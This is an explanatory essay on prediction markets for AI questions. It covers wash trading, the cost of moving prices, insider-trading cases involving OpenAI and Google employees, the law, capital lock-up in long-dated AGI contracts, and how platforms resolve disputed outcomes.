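On Manifold, an account can become large by borrowing. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a user who noticed that prices rarely get close to 100%, even for near-certainties. The user borrowed play money from other users and from Manifold itself, then lost it betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. The user tried to escape the debt through a false resolution of a market on the Canadian election, but failed and ended up about Ṁ5 million in debt, 5,000 times the balance Manifold once gave new users. Such borrowing is a problem for the theory that play-money prices become more accurate because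 good forecasters accumulate influence, since borrowers can gain influence without having forecast well.

### Fake volume and altered events

If two accounts pass 1,000 shares back and forth ten times at 50 cents, they add $5,000 to a market's volume without changing what either of them owns. This is wash trading, which is illegal in the United States. Traders may do it hoping that a crypto platform will reward its most active users with free tokens.

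Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for clusters of Polymarket accounts that traded mostly with each other. They estimated that such trading peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024. It made up roughly a quarter of volume over about three years, according to Gizmodo's *Study Finds Around a Quarter of Polymarket Trades Are Fake*. These are estimates, and honest market makers can produce similar patterns. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. High volume is therefore weak evidence that a price would be hard to move, and the size of the offers near the current price is a better guide.

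A separate problem is that some people can change the event a market is predicting. At the end of a Coinbase earnings call, chief executive Brian Armstrong read out a list of words because people had bet on whether the company would say them. He later called his remarks trolling. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the size of that market at $50,000, a trivial sum for a billionaire. It argues that such incidents get too much attention, given that Polymarket resolves about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000.

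A single company controls the outcome of many AI contracts. OpenAI, for example, could settle the contract on whether it will announce AGI by publishing one sentence. Informed traders can't correct this kind of manipulation, because anyone who bets against the party controlling the outcome will probably lose. They have the same problem when someone tampers with the source used to resolve a market.

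### The cost of moving an AI market by ten points

In the Manifold market on whether OpenAI would claim AGI in 2025, a single purchase of Ṁ500 moved the price from 23% to 15%. If the whole purchase went through a standard pool with equal weights, the pool held roughly 1,660 YES shares and 496 NO shares beforehand.

In such a pool, the odds of YES rise with the square of the number of NO shares. Moving the price from 23% to 33% multiplies the odds by 1.65, so the number of NO shares must grow by a factor of √1.65, or about 1.284. The buyer must therefore spend 0.284 × 496 = Ṁ141.

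For that, the buyer gets about 508 YES shares. If the true chance is still 23%, the shares are worth Ṁ117 on average, so the ten-point move costs only Ṁ24 in expectation. Someone who pushes the price back to 23% can expect to gain the same Ṁ24, but has to put up Ṁ367, because NO shares are expensive when YES is cheap. A return of about 6.5% may not seem worth the trouble if the market won't resolve for a year.

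Each 4-point move in Rasooly and Rozzi's sweepcash experiment also cost little in dollars, $15.72 on average and never more than $175. For a pool starting at 50%, those amounts imply costs of about $42 and $470 for a ten-point move.

If a ten-point distortion faded at the average rate in Rasooly and Rozzi's play-money experiment, about 7.5 points would remain after a week and nearly 6 after two months. In a market with no trades in the previous day, about 8 points would remain after a week. A larger jump might arouse more suspicion and fade faster, but Rasooly and Rozzi didn't test one.

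Comparing platforms can help expose a distorted price, as it did with Romney's price on Intrade. The comparison is harder for AGI, because markets define it differently. A sudden jump in one market that doesn't appear in others on the same subject is more suspicious than a long-standing gap.

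## Trading in AI companies and models, and insider information

Most AI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi are about what a few companies will do in the coming days, weeks or months. The people who know most about these questions often work at those companies, and some of them can change the outcome.

| Subject | Example | What settles the contract | Who may know early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" | The Arena leaderboard | Staff at AI companies and at Arena |
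| Release date | A new OpenAI language model by 13 December 2025 | The release | Staff, testers and business partners |
| Benchmark score | Top of LiveBench's coding table on 31 December 2026 | The table on that day | Developers who run the test privately |
| Listing and valuation | Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market debut | The debut | Executives, bankers and lawyers |
| Company decision | OpenAI announcing that it has achieved AGI | OpenAI's statement | Executives |

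The "best model" markets recur most often, usually every week or month. Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. Under the usual formula, a model rated 10 points above another should win about 51% of their contests, and one rated 50 points above about 57%. A model can therefore take first place by a margin that most users would never notice.

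Prices in such a market depend heavily on release dates. Suppose one company leads comfortably, and traders see a 30% chance that its rival will release a new model before the month ends and a 60% chance that such a model would take first place. The rival's share should cost 18 cents and the leader's 82. Someone who knows the new model is coming can buy the rival's share for 18 cents when it is worth 60, while someone who knows the rival has postponed it can pay 82 cents for a share in the leader worth nearly $1.

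### How much people trade and what it is good for

AI accounts for a small part of prediction market trading. In the Asterisk article on trading volume and accuracy, which used data from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, Dan Schwarz counted "some dozens" of markets tracking AI, with $25 million in volume on which labs would have the top models on certain dates. The other markets Schwarz considered potentially useful, on subjects such as wars, tariffs and interest rates, had about $6.6 billion in volume, so AI's share was roughly 0.4%. Traders put $238 million on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve, more than nine times the AI total.

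A few markets attract most of the money. In early 2026, the markets Schwarz classed as useful had an average volume of about $1 million but a median of $42,000. If the AI markets follow the same pattern, a typical one has much less volume than an equal share of the $25 million total. Some of the volume on Polymarket may also be wash trading.

Schwarz doubts that the leaderboard markets help anyone make a decision. A firm choosing an AI supplier for the next two years learns little from a forecast of who will lead on Friday. Schwarz also objects to Arena because it measures votes rather than task performance, and because AI experts don't consider it credible. Schwarz thinks the exchanges list these contracts to serve bettors.

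That criticism applies more to the weekly contracts than to AI markets in general. Kalshi's LiveBench contracts use a benchmark with objectively scored answers, and traders were pricing them four months before they settled. Votes also measure which model people prefer, which matters commercially. Frequent questions are useful even if each one is trivial, because they produce a track record quickly, while it may take years to find out whether traders in a contract on AGI before 2030 were well informed.

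Schwarz concedes that better markets could develop, since people and organisations would plausibly want good forecasts of new technology. Google filled its 2005 internal market with entertaining questions to attract users, and Schwarz did the same when setting up its successor in 2020. But so far, the growth of sports and cryptocurrency betting has not consistently led to growth in the markets Schwarz considers useful.

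### A model release seen from the market

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. In the week before, according to The Information, a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. Four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total.

In a market like this one, the price should normally fall as the deadline approaches. Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance of a release on any given day. With seven days left, the chance of a release before the deadline is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. With two days left and still no release, it is 19%. On the day of the release, the price jumps to nearly $1.

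Someone who knows a model's release date can wait until two days before the market's deadline, buy a contract for 19 cents and collect $1. But if several people do this with enough money, the price stops falling or starts to rise before the announcement. A rise in the last days before any news is therefore more suspicious than a jump on release day, when everyone can see the news. It still isn't proof of insider trading, because a reporter may have published the expected date or someone may have found the model's name in a public software update.

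The timing of the bets on GPT-5.2 is consistent with either inside information or a good guess, and $13,000 is not a very large sum for four accounts. The Information reported suspicions that some successful accounts belong to employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but it did not establish who owned these four.

### Cases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has confirmed one case. Early in 2026, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee for using confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell what the employee bet on, how much they made or whether the case involved GPT-5.2.

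The best-documented case concerns Google's list of the year's most popular searches. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. The CFTC sued Spagnuolo the same day. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that Spagnuolo looked up confidential search data in an internal tool and traded on it through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, the account allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million.

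One of the bets was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of the year. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo placed it on 27 November, a week before Google published the list, according to Knauth of Reuters. In *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a post on a personal finance blog, Dubach (2026) says the account paid about 5 cents a share when the market price implied a 0.2% chance. The two figures must come from different moments, but a large purchase could itself have raised the price from one to the other. At either price, most traders thought D4vd had almost no chance.

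The account made a profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million, which means it paid about 70 cents for each dollar it collected. Most of the trading therefore can't have been on long shots, and much of the money must have gone on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, perhaps including particular people *not* making the list.

Long before the charges, on 4 December, the blockchain engineer Haeju Jeong posted that the account had won 22 of 23 bets on the search rankings. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* reproduces the post. If each bet had an independent 70% chance, a trader would do that well about once in 340 attempts. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because Polymarket has many thousands of traders and bets on the same list are not independent. Prosecutors also say Spagnuolo opened the data shortly before trading, and the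 FBI traced the account's cryptocurrency payments, according to Courthouse News.

On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the bets were ordinary gambling, that the United States had no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign site, and that the internal information he was accused of using had no commercial value to Google. Wired noted, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), that they did not outright deny he had used it.

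Dubach reports that the AlphaRaccoon account had also made more than $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0 in November 2025. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention those bets, so the idea that they were based on inside information is an inference from the account's other trades.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from trading patterns. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It considered each account's age, trading history and size of investment, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Another company, Compound AI, used AI agents to search Polymarket's records and found accounts that were "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates. At least one traded only in markets about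 OpenAI.

A new account that makes one large, well-timed bet deserves attention, but it could also belong to an enthusiast who joined to bet on a favourite company. A high success rate is not conclusive either, because it has to be compared with the prices the traders paid. About 85% of the trades flagged by Polysights, a third detection service, won. That rate would match the odds implied by the price if the traders had paid an average of 85 cents a share, but would far exceed them if they had paid an average of 30 cents.

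### When trading on a secret is illegal

Traders are expected to know things that others don't. A farmer can trade grain futures after seeing how badly the crop is doing, and someone who spends a week testing a new model can bet on its benchmark scores. US law mainly forbids *misappropriation*, which means trading on someone else's information in breach of a duty to them. The finance columnist Matt Levine describes insider trading as more about theft than unfairness.

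The main rule for derivatives is CFTC Rule 180.1, which prohibits fraud in connection with swaps, futures and other commodity contracts. The agency modelled it on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the basis of most insider-trading cases in the stock market. An OpenAI employee who has promised to keep a release date secret and then bets on it breaks a duty to OpenAI, but a stranger who overhears the date in a restaurant generally has no such duty. On this theory of misappropriation, OpenAI itself could bet on its own release date, although other rules might still stop it.

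In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory about two cases in which Kalshi had punished traders under its own rules, and warned that the agency could also prosecute such conduct under Rule 180.1. One case involved a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. Pollard (2026) reported in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* that Kalshi found the editor had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, and that the editor's employer fired them.

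The first US criminal case followed in April. A grand jury indicted Gannon Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier who had helped plan the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Prosecutors allege that he staked about $34,000 on Polymarket contracts about Maduro's removal and a US invasion, and won more than $400,000. The charges include theft of government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty. The trial was due to begin on 7 December 2026, and less than a week earlier the defence was still disputing whether it should be held in New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

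Both defendants argue that their contracts were not swaps, the same argument that states make when they try to apply their gambling laws to Kalshi. If the states win on that point, federal regulators could also lose much of their power over insiders. *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Manhattan refused in November to treat a betting exchange's sports contracts as swaps. In the Maduro case, prosecutors call the contracts "inherently economic" and say they would qualify as swaps even under one appeals court's narrower test (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). At an October hearing, the judge, Margaret Garnett, seemed inclined to agree and asked the defence to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. She also said "The swap is just part of it" and described the misuse of official information as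 the core of the alleged crime (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

Contracts on AI releases are probably easier to defend as swaps than contracts on search rankings are, because a new model can affect its maker's revenue and its competitors' share prices. It is hard to name anyone who needs to hedge against a search ranking result, such as D4vd topping a list.

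Wire fraud doesn't depend on the definition of a swap, but it requires a scheme to take money or property. That is why Spagnuolo's lawyers say the search data had no commercial value. In 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Manhattan threw out the fraud conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, partly because the trial judge had told jurors that the information didn't need to have commercial value to the company. An unannounced model's release date or benchmark scores would more clearly count as valuable business information. The objection about jurisdiction would also be weaker for an employee who lives and trades in California.

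### What exchanges and employers forbid

Kalshi prohibits insider trading and verifies its users' identities. By early 2026 it had completed more than 200 investigations in a year using a surveillance system called Poirot, according to Dubach. 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) reported that in June Kalshi said it would ask traders in some sensitive markets about their jobs and set up a channel for whistleblowers. Asking about jobs makes it harder for an OpenAI employee to trade openly, but a friend or relative can still place the bet.

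Polymarket's international site has let people trade through cryptocurrency wallets without proving who they are. Dubach wrote in February that its terms of service did not specifically mention insider trading. Garnett said in October that every user must agree not to use inside information. Polymarket may have changed its terms between those dates, and the version in force at the time of a trade could matter in court. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026).

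The site's records make anonymous traders unusually easy to watch. Anyone can see that a wallet has won a string of bets on OpenAI, but not who owns it. To identify the owner, investigators usually have to trace the wallet's funds to an exchange that has checked the owner's identity.

Employers can act more easily than prosecutors, because they can dismiss someone for breaking a confidentiality agreement without proving that a contract was a swap. OpenAI's policy bars employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Google says the tool that Spagnuolo allegedly used was open to all employees, but it displayed a "Google Confidential" banner, and Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026)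 advises companies to check that their rules cover event contracts. Many such rules were written for share trading, and the Google case involved search trends, not earnings or mergers.

### Whether insiders help

Some supporters of prediction markets want insiders to trade because this makes prices more accurate for everyone who reads them. For example, an employee who knows that a model will come out on Thursday moves the price towards the truth by buying. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information on the grounds that they provide a "signal". Some traders strengthen the effect by running bots that copy suspected insiders, and one bot reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 during the Maduro operation.

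The objection to insider trading is that insiders need someone to trade against, and their presence worsens the prices other traders get. Suppose a market maker thinks a release by Friday is 50% likely, and 10% of traders know the answer while the rest buy or sell YES at random. The next order will be a purchase 55% of the time if the answer is yes and 45% if it is no. To break even, the market maker has to sell YES at 55 cents and buy it at 45. If 30% of traders are insiders, those prices become 65 and 35 cents, so an ordinary buyer pays 65 cents for a share worth 50 on average.

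Each purchase is also more informative when insiders are common. It raises the market maker's estimate from 50% to 65%, compared with 55% when only a tenth of traders are insiders. So insiders can make the price more informative for readers as long as other people keep trading. But ordinary traders who lose 15 cents a share have good reason to leave. When they do, insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, the gap between buying and selling prices widens, and more people leave. Dubach compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't recognise bad cars offer less for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling. The economist Eric Zitzewitz similarly says that prediction markets need "loads of uninformed investors".

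Insiders can also discourage research. Someone who studies a company's past releases to estimate the next date will lose to an employee who has seen the schedule. If such researchers give up, the price may be accurate only when an insider trades, and readers can't easily tell whether one has.

Insider trading on most AI contracts seems to benefit readers little. They could have learned of GPT-5.2's release from an insider's bet a few days before OpenAI announced it, but there was little they could do with the information. Knowing about a decision a year away would be more useful, but an employee who wants a quick profit has less reason to bet on it.

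Insider trades can reveal a secret that may be worth more than the forecast they improve. A competitor that sees a suspicious price rise, for example, can bring forward its own launch. The danger is much greater with military secrets. In February 2026, Israel indicted two people for allegedly using classified information to bet on strikes against Iran, and its security services said the bets had put operations at risk.

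Insiders who can change the outcome cause a different problem. Suppose a manager can choose whether to launch a model on Friday or the following Monday, and YES shares in a Friday launch cost 30 cents. If the manager bought 20,000 NO shares at 70 cents each, they would make $6,000 by waiting until Monday. The market's forecast of a delay would then be correct, but only because the manager had bet on it.

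## Thin trading and locked-up capital in long-dated AI markets

A contract on a distant event such as AGI can stay mispriced even if traders know the true odds and act rationally. A trader who corrects the price may have to wait years to be paid, and the money they put up could have earned a return elsewhere. This is less of a problem for a contract on which AI model will be best next week, because it pays out so soon.

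Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, the contract settles in five years, and safe assets pay 4% a year. A dollar received in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵ dollars today, or 82.2 cents. A NO share has a 99% chance of paying that dollar, so it is worth 81.4 cents. Buying NO at that price is equivalent to selling YES at 18.6 cents, so selling YES is worthwhile only above 18.6 cents. A YES buyer should offer at most 0.8 cents.

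If a few enthusiasts push YES to 15 cents, people who know the true chance is 1% have no financial reason to correct the price. Buying NO at 85 cents would earn them an average of 16% over five years, while the safe asset would earn them 22%.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out the general case by adding a delay to Manski's model. People neither buy nor sell if their beliefs fall within a certain band around the price. With five years to resolution and a 4% annual interest rate, the band is 21.7 percentage points wide, running from 39% to 61% at a price of 50 cents. At 80 cents it runs from 76% to 97%, so it excludes more potential buyers than sellers, and the price tends to fall. At 20 cents it runs from 3% to 24%, and the price tends to rise. Long delays therefore usually push prices towards 50%.

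### Interest, rewards and loans

An exchange can close the gap by paying interest on open positions. The table shows the same five-year contract for traders with different alternatives, assuming the exchange pays interest on the position's market value.

| What the trader could earn elsewhere | Interest on the position | Value of NO | YES price above which selling pays | Most a buyer should pay for YES |
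|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 81.4¢ | 18.6¢ | 0.8¢ |
| 4% | 3.5% | 96.6¢ | 3.4¢ | 1.0¢ |
| 4% | 4% | 99.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 1.0¢ |
| 10% | None | 61.5¢ | 38.5¢ | 0.6¢ |
| 10% | 4% | 74.8¢ | 25.2¢ | 0.8¢ |

The last two rows assume that the trader would otherwise buy shares and expects them to return 10% a year. Prediction markets, like shares, are riskier than a savings account.

In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% on cash and open positions. The rate was 3.50% on 4 December 2026, and Kalshi can change it at any time. It pays only US users whose cash and positions average at least $250 over the month, and it values positions at their last traded price.

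In early December 2026, Polymarket was paying a variable "holding reward" of 4.00%, but only in markets it selects. In March, it listed 13 eligible events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. Unless it has since added AI markets to the list, traders who hold AI contracts get no reward while their money is tied up. Polymarket checks each account at a random time every hour, values the shares at the midpoint price and pays the reward daily.

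Rewarding only some markets could backfire. Someone who holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares in an eligible market earns about 4% whatever the outcome. Gebele and Matthes (2026) suggest in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that traders might then demand a higher return in markets without the reward, though the data don't yet clearly show this.

Polymarket also frees some locked-up money in certain events with several possible outcomes. If exactly one of eight outcomes must happen, a trader who holds one NO share on each of seven will collect at least $6. Polymarket lets the trader exchange those seven shares for $6 and a YES share in the eighth outcome, so only the last dollar stays locked up. Gebele and Matthes found that prices of near-certain shares in such events were closer to $1, especially when there were many outcomes. An exchange could apply this to AGI markets by offering separate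 date ranges instead of overlapping deadlines.

Manifold has relied mainly on loans. In *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, the blogger zeroexpectation describes a system that each day lends traders 1% of the play money still tied up in a bet and collects the loans when the market resolves. zeroexpectation argues that this helps very little. For a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day, a fair Ṁ100 bet lasting a week loses Ṁ6.8 in value without loans and Ṁ6.6 with them. But a week is too short to judge the loans properly. In the five-year example, the same loans would raise the value of a NO share from 81.4% to about 97.7% of its payout, because the trader gets nearly all the stake back within a year.

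Loan limits reduce that benefit. Manifold's *New financial system* (January 2026) capped most users' total loans at 100% of their net worth and loans on any one market at 5%. Users near the overall cap complained that it pushed them towards short-term markets. Users can also take out margin loans at any time, but these cost 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year. Manifold briefly paid 5% annual interest on positions, then stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

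### How much interest helps

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested interest-bearing positions in simulated markets, each with ten AI traders. Every trader received $10,000 and a good but imperfect clue about an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. The event was four days away in some markets and two years away in others. The traders could also put money into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a riskier one with an expected return of 10%.

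When positions paid no interest, the traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day markets but only 17% into the two-year ones. Paying 4% interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy caused by the longer wait. Even without interest, the longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with the 6 or so that theory predicted.

The small bias may reflect these traders more than real markets. When the true chance is 5%, a NO share that pays out in two years is worth about 88 cents to someone who could safely earn 4% a year. Prices were so close to the true probability that some traders must have paid well over 88 cents, accepting a lower expected return than the safe asset offered. The traders also had much better evidence than anyone has about AGI.

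Page and Clemen found a stronger bias in Intrade's long-dated markets, even though Intrade paid bank-rate interest on balances above $20,000. They suggested that successful traders give up more than bank interest when they lock up money, because they could otherwise use it for several profitable short-term bets.

### Horizon and bias in real prices

Researchers have long observed a *favourite-longshot bias*, in which contracts on likely events are priced too low and contracts on unlikely ones too high. Page and Clemen measured it in more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 Intrade markets. Events priced at 20 cents happened about 15% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents about 87% of the time. In political markets the figures were 11% and 93%. The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before the market expired. None of the markets lasted two years, so the study gives no direct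 evidence about five-year contracts.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer data from Kalshi and Polymarket. It used a calibration slope, which is 1 when prices match outcomes and higher when prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. At 1.32, a 10-cent price corresponds to a chance of about 5%, if prices have no general tilt towards YES or NO. The undergraduate thesis *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026) covers 188,509 Polymarket markets and reports that the bias appeared in every subject and was larger when more time was left.

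Lock-up can't explain all of this. At 4% annual interest, a one-year wait could raise the price of an event with a 5% chance to about 9 cents at most. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a slope of 1.34 even in the last hour, when waiting costs almost nothing. Le has no separate AI category, so it isn't clear whether AI contracts behave more like political contracts or like sports contracts, whose prices were too close to 50% until the final week, when they were nearly calibrated.

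Gebele and Matthes tried to isolate the cost of waiting by looking at contracts that were almost certain to pay. During 2025, NO shares in whether Jesus Christ would return that year cost about 96 cents for months, so buyers were in effect lending money at 4.2%. Across many such contracts, they estimated that traders wanted an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Adjusting prices for this return removed 48% to 88% of the extra underpricing of near-certain contracts at longer horizons. They acknowledge that some of the estimated return may reflect doubt about the outcome.

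The correction made much less difference to overall accuracy, improving the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106 for prices more than 180 days ahead. Lock-up matters most when a reader wants to know whether the chance of an unlikely event, such as a catastrophe, is 1% or 5%.

### Volume and the AGI contracts

Dan Schwarz reported in Asterisk that higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. These markets made up roughly a quarter of the sample. Schwarz checked prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. The pattern may not have appeared in shorter markets because exciting topics attract poorly informed bettors first and experts need time to arrive. Another possible explanation is that high volume sometimes comes from a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

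Page and Clemen, by contrast, found no significant link between volume and the size of the bias. The two results are compatible, since prices in a busy market could have smaller random errors and still be too close to 50%.

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 shows how thin trading can be. On 18 May 2026, Orrery's market-tracking page *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed a price of 14 cents and liquidity of $9,100. Only $10 had changed hands in 24 hours, enough for about 70 YES shares, yet the price had risen by half a cent. (A midpoint can move without a trade if someone changes an offer.) By 3 June, total volume had reached $78,330 (ClearMarket, 2026), more than the $42,000 median for the markets Schwarz considered useful, so this contract was not unusually obscure.

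Locked-up capital explains little of the 14-cent YES price. With seven and a half months left, it could explain a price of only about 2.4 cents if traders were certain that OpenAI would make no announcement. At 14 cents, a trader with that certainty could buy NO for 86 cents and earn 16%. But so little money is on offer that the total profit might not justify much research.

Waiting matters more for Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030, which stood at 44% in April 2026. If Kalshi paid no interest, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would have no reason to trade at any estimate between about 35% and 51%. Kalshi's current interest rate of 3.50% narrows that range to 43% to 45%. For a trader who expects 10% a year from shares, the range is still about 30% to 55%, even with Kalshi's interest. These upper limits are slightly too high, because a YES holder gets paid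 early if the announcement comes before the deadline, while a NO holder has to wait until then.

### When the winner can't collect

Paying interest can't correct the price of a contract on human extinction. After extinction, nobody would be left to collect on a YES share, so the share is worthless as an investment however likely extinction is. A NO buyer can ignore the risk too, because money in a bank would be just as useless after extinction. In the five-year example, a NO share is therefore worth 82.2 cents whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and YES can trade anywhere from zero to 17.8 cents. Paying 4% interest would pull YES towards zero in both cases, so the price would look more precise but still contain no information about the risk.

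Scores have the same flaw, because Metaculus can score forecasters on an extinction question only if humanity survives. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore answer as close to 0% as the site allows. The community's forecast of a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI is informative only to the extent that people answered honestly without an incentive to do so.

Less extreme changes can distort prices in either direction. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a dollar would be only a tenth as useful if it did, perhaps because AI had made most goods almost free. Even with no delay, a YES share would be worth buying only below about 9 cents. If a trader would instead lose their job in the event and find each dollar three times as useful, they would pay up to 75 cents. AGI could plausibly have either effect, so two people who agree on its probability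 may still want to trade.

### Paying first or settling sooner

Someone who bets on human extinction can use their winnings only if the bet is paid up front. For example, a sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays $200 in five years if humanity survives. Neither has to leave money with an exchange, but the sceptic has to trust the other person to pay.

We can infer little about extinction risk from the terms of such a bet, because the bet is also a loan at 14.9% a year. A worried person who can borrow from a bank at 8% would do better to do that, since they wouldn't have to repay the bank after extinction either. The sceptic earns 14.9% a year in every future in which money is still useful, so they could accept the bet without thinking the risk is low. For ordinary events, people who trust each other can avoid lock-up more simply by betting without collateral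 and paying when the result is known, as zeroexpectation points out.

An exchange could also settle a contract on a later forecast. Traders could bet on what the Metaculus median will be in a year, rather than on whether AGI arrives by 2035. At 4% interest, tying up money for a year costs less than 4 cents per dollar of payout, and traders would be paid while they can still use the money.

A contract that settles on a later forecast is only as good as that forecast. If later forecasters are well calibrated, their estimates should on average match today's true probability, but if they all make the same mistake, traders profit by predicting it. If the contract settled on the price in a thin market, people would also be tempted to move that price on the final day, so an average over several weeks would be safer. On questions about extinction, traders would be predicting the answers of forecasters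 who gain nothing from being right.

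## Who decides how an AI question resolves

Someone has to decide what happened before anyone can collect on a contract. This is easy for a football game, but when the question is whether an AI has passed a Turing test, the decision can be harder to forecast than the technology. Each of the four main platforms assigns the decision to different people.

On Kalshi, a staff member judges whether events satisfy the rules the company filed. Staff can have to follow the wording of those rules even when it gives an odd answer. In a market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience, Kalshi had promised to settle once a major news outlet published a figure. *The New York Times* published one within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. According to *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi kept to the first figure, so people who had bet on the correct number lost.

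On Polymarket, the first dispute over a proposed outcome only leads to a new proposal. A second dispute sends the question to holders of the UMA token, who vote with tokens they have staked. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners.

The penalty encourages people to vote with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A voter who believes the answer is NO but expects most others to vote YES does better by voting YES. The vote still usually reaches the right answer, because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on and because the UMA token would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes. Polymarket can also post its own opinion, which voters almost always follow.

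Manifold normally lets the question's creator decide, and moderators can step in if needed. The rules of *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a market on a well-known Turing test bet, allow for "mod consensus or N/A" if the result is ambiguous.

Metaculus' administrators have historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Annulment spares forecasters an arbitrary score, but it can also change what a forecast means. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, and administrators would annul half the cases in which it happened because the outcome was unclear, only a third of the remaining cases would resolve yes, so a forecaster who cares about points should say 33%.

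### Two failures outside AI

In February 2025, the United States and Ukraine seemed to have agreed a deal on Ukrainian minerals. UMA voters decided that it didn't count as a full agreement, and the deal soon collapsed. In March, while Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, holders of YES shares argued again that the February agreement qualified. With two minutes left in the vote, an employee posted that the answer should be NO. That was too late for voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to match the leading answer, and YES won with 99%. *Mantic Monday* calls this the only case on its list in which the oracle really broke down.

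In the other case, the source was wrong. A market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. A few hours before the deadline, when the price was close to zero, the map changed to show the town under Russian control. Polymarket settled the market as YES, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the edit was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Many AI markets also depend on a single web page, and the people who maintain it can see the market prices.

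### Metaculus' two AGI questions

Metaculus' most quoted AI questions ask when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system. Each system must meet four requirements. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the requirements for the weaker system, and Manifold copied those for the stronger one.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
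|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd questions, which test what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT maths section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer |
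| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

In both cases, a single unified system has to do everything, so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't qualify.

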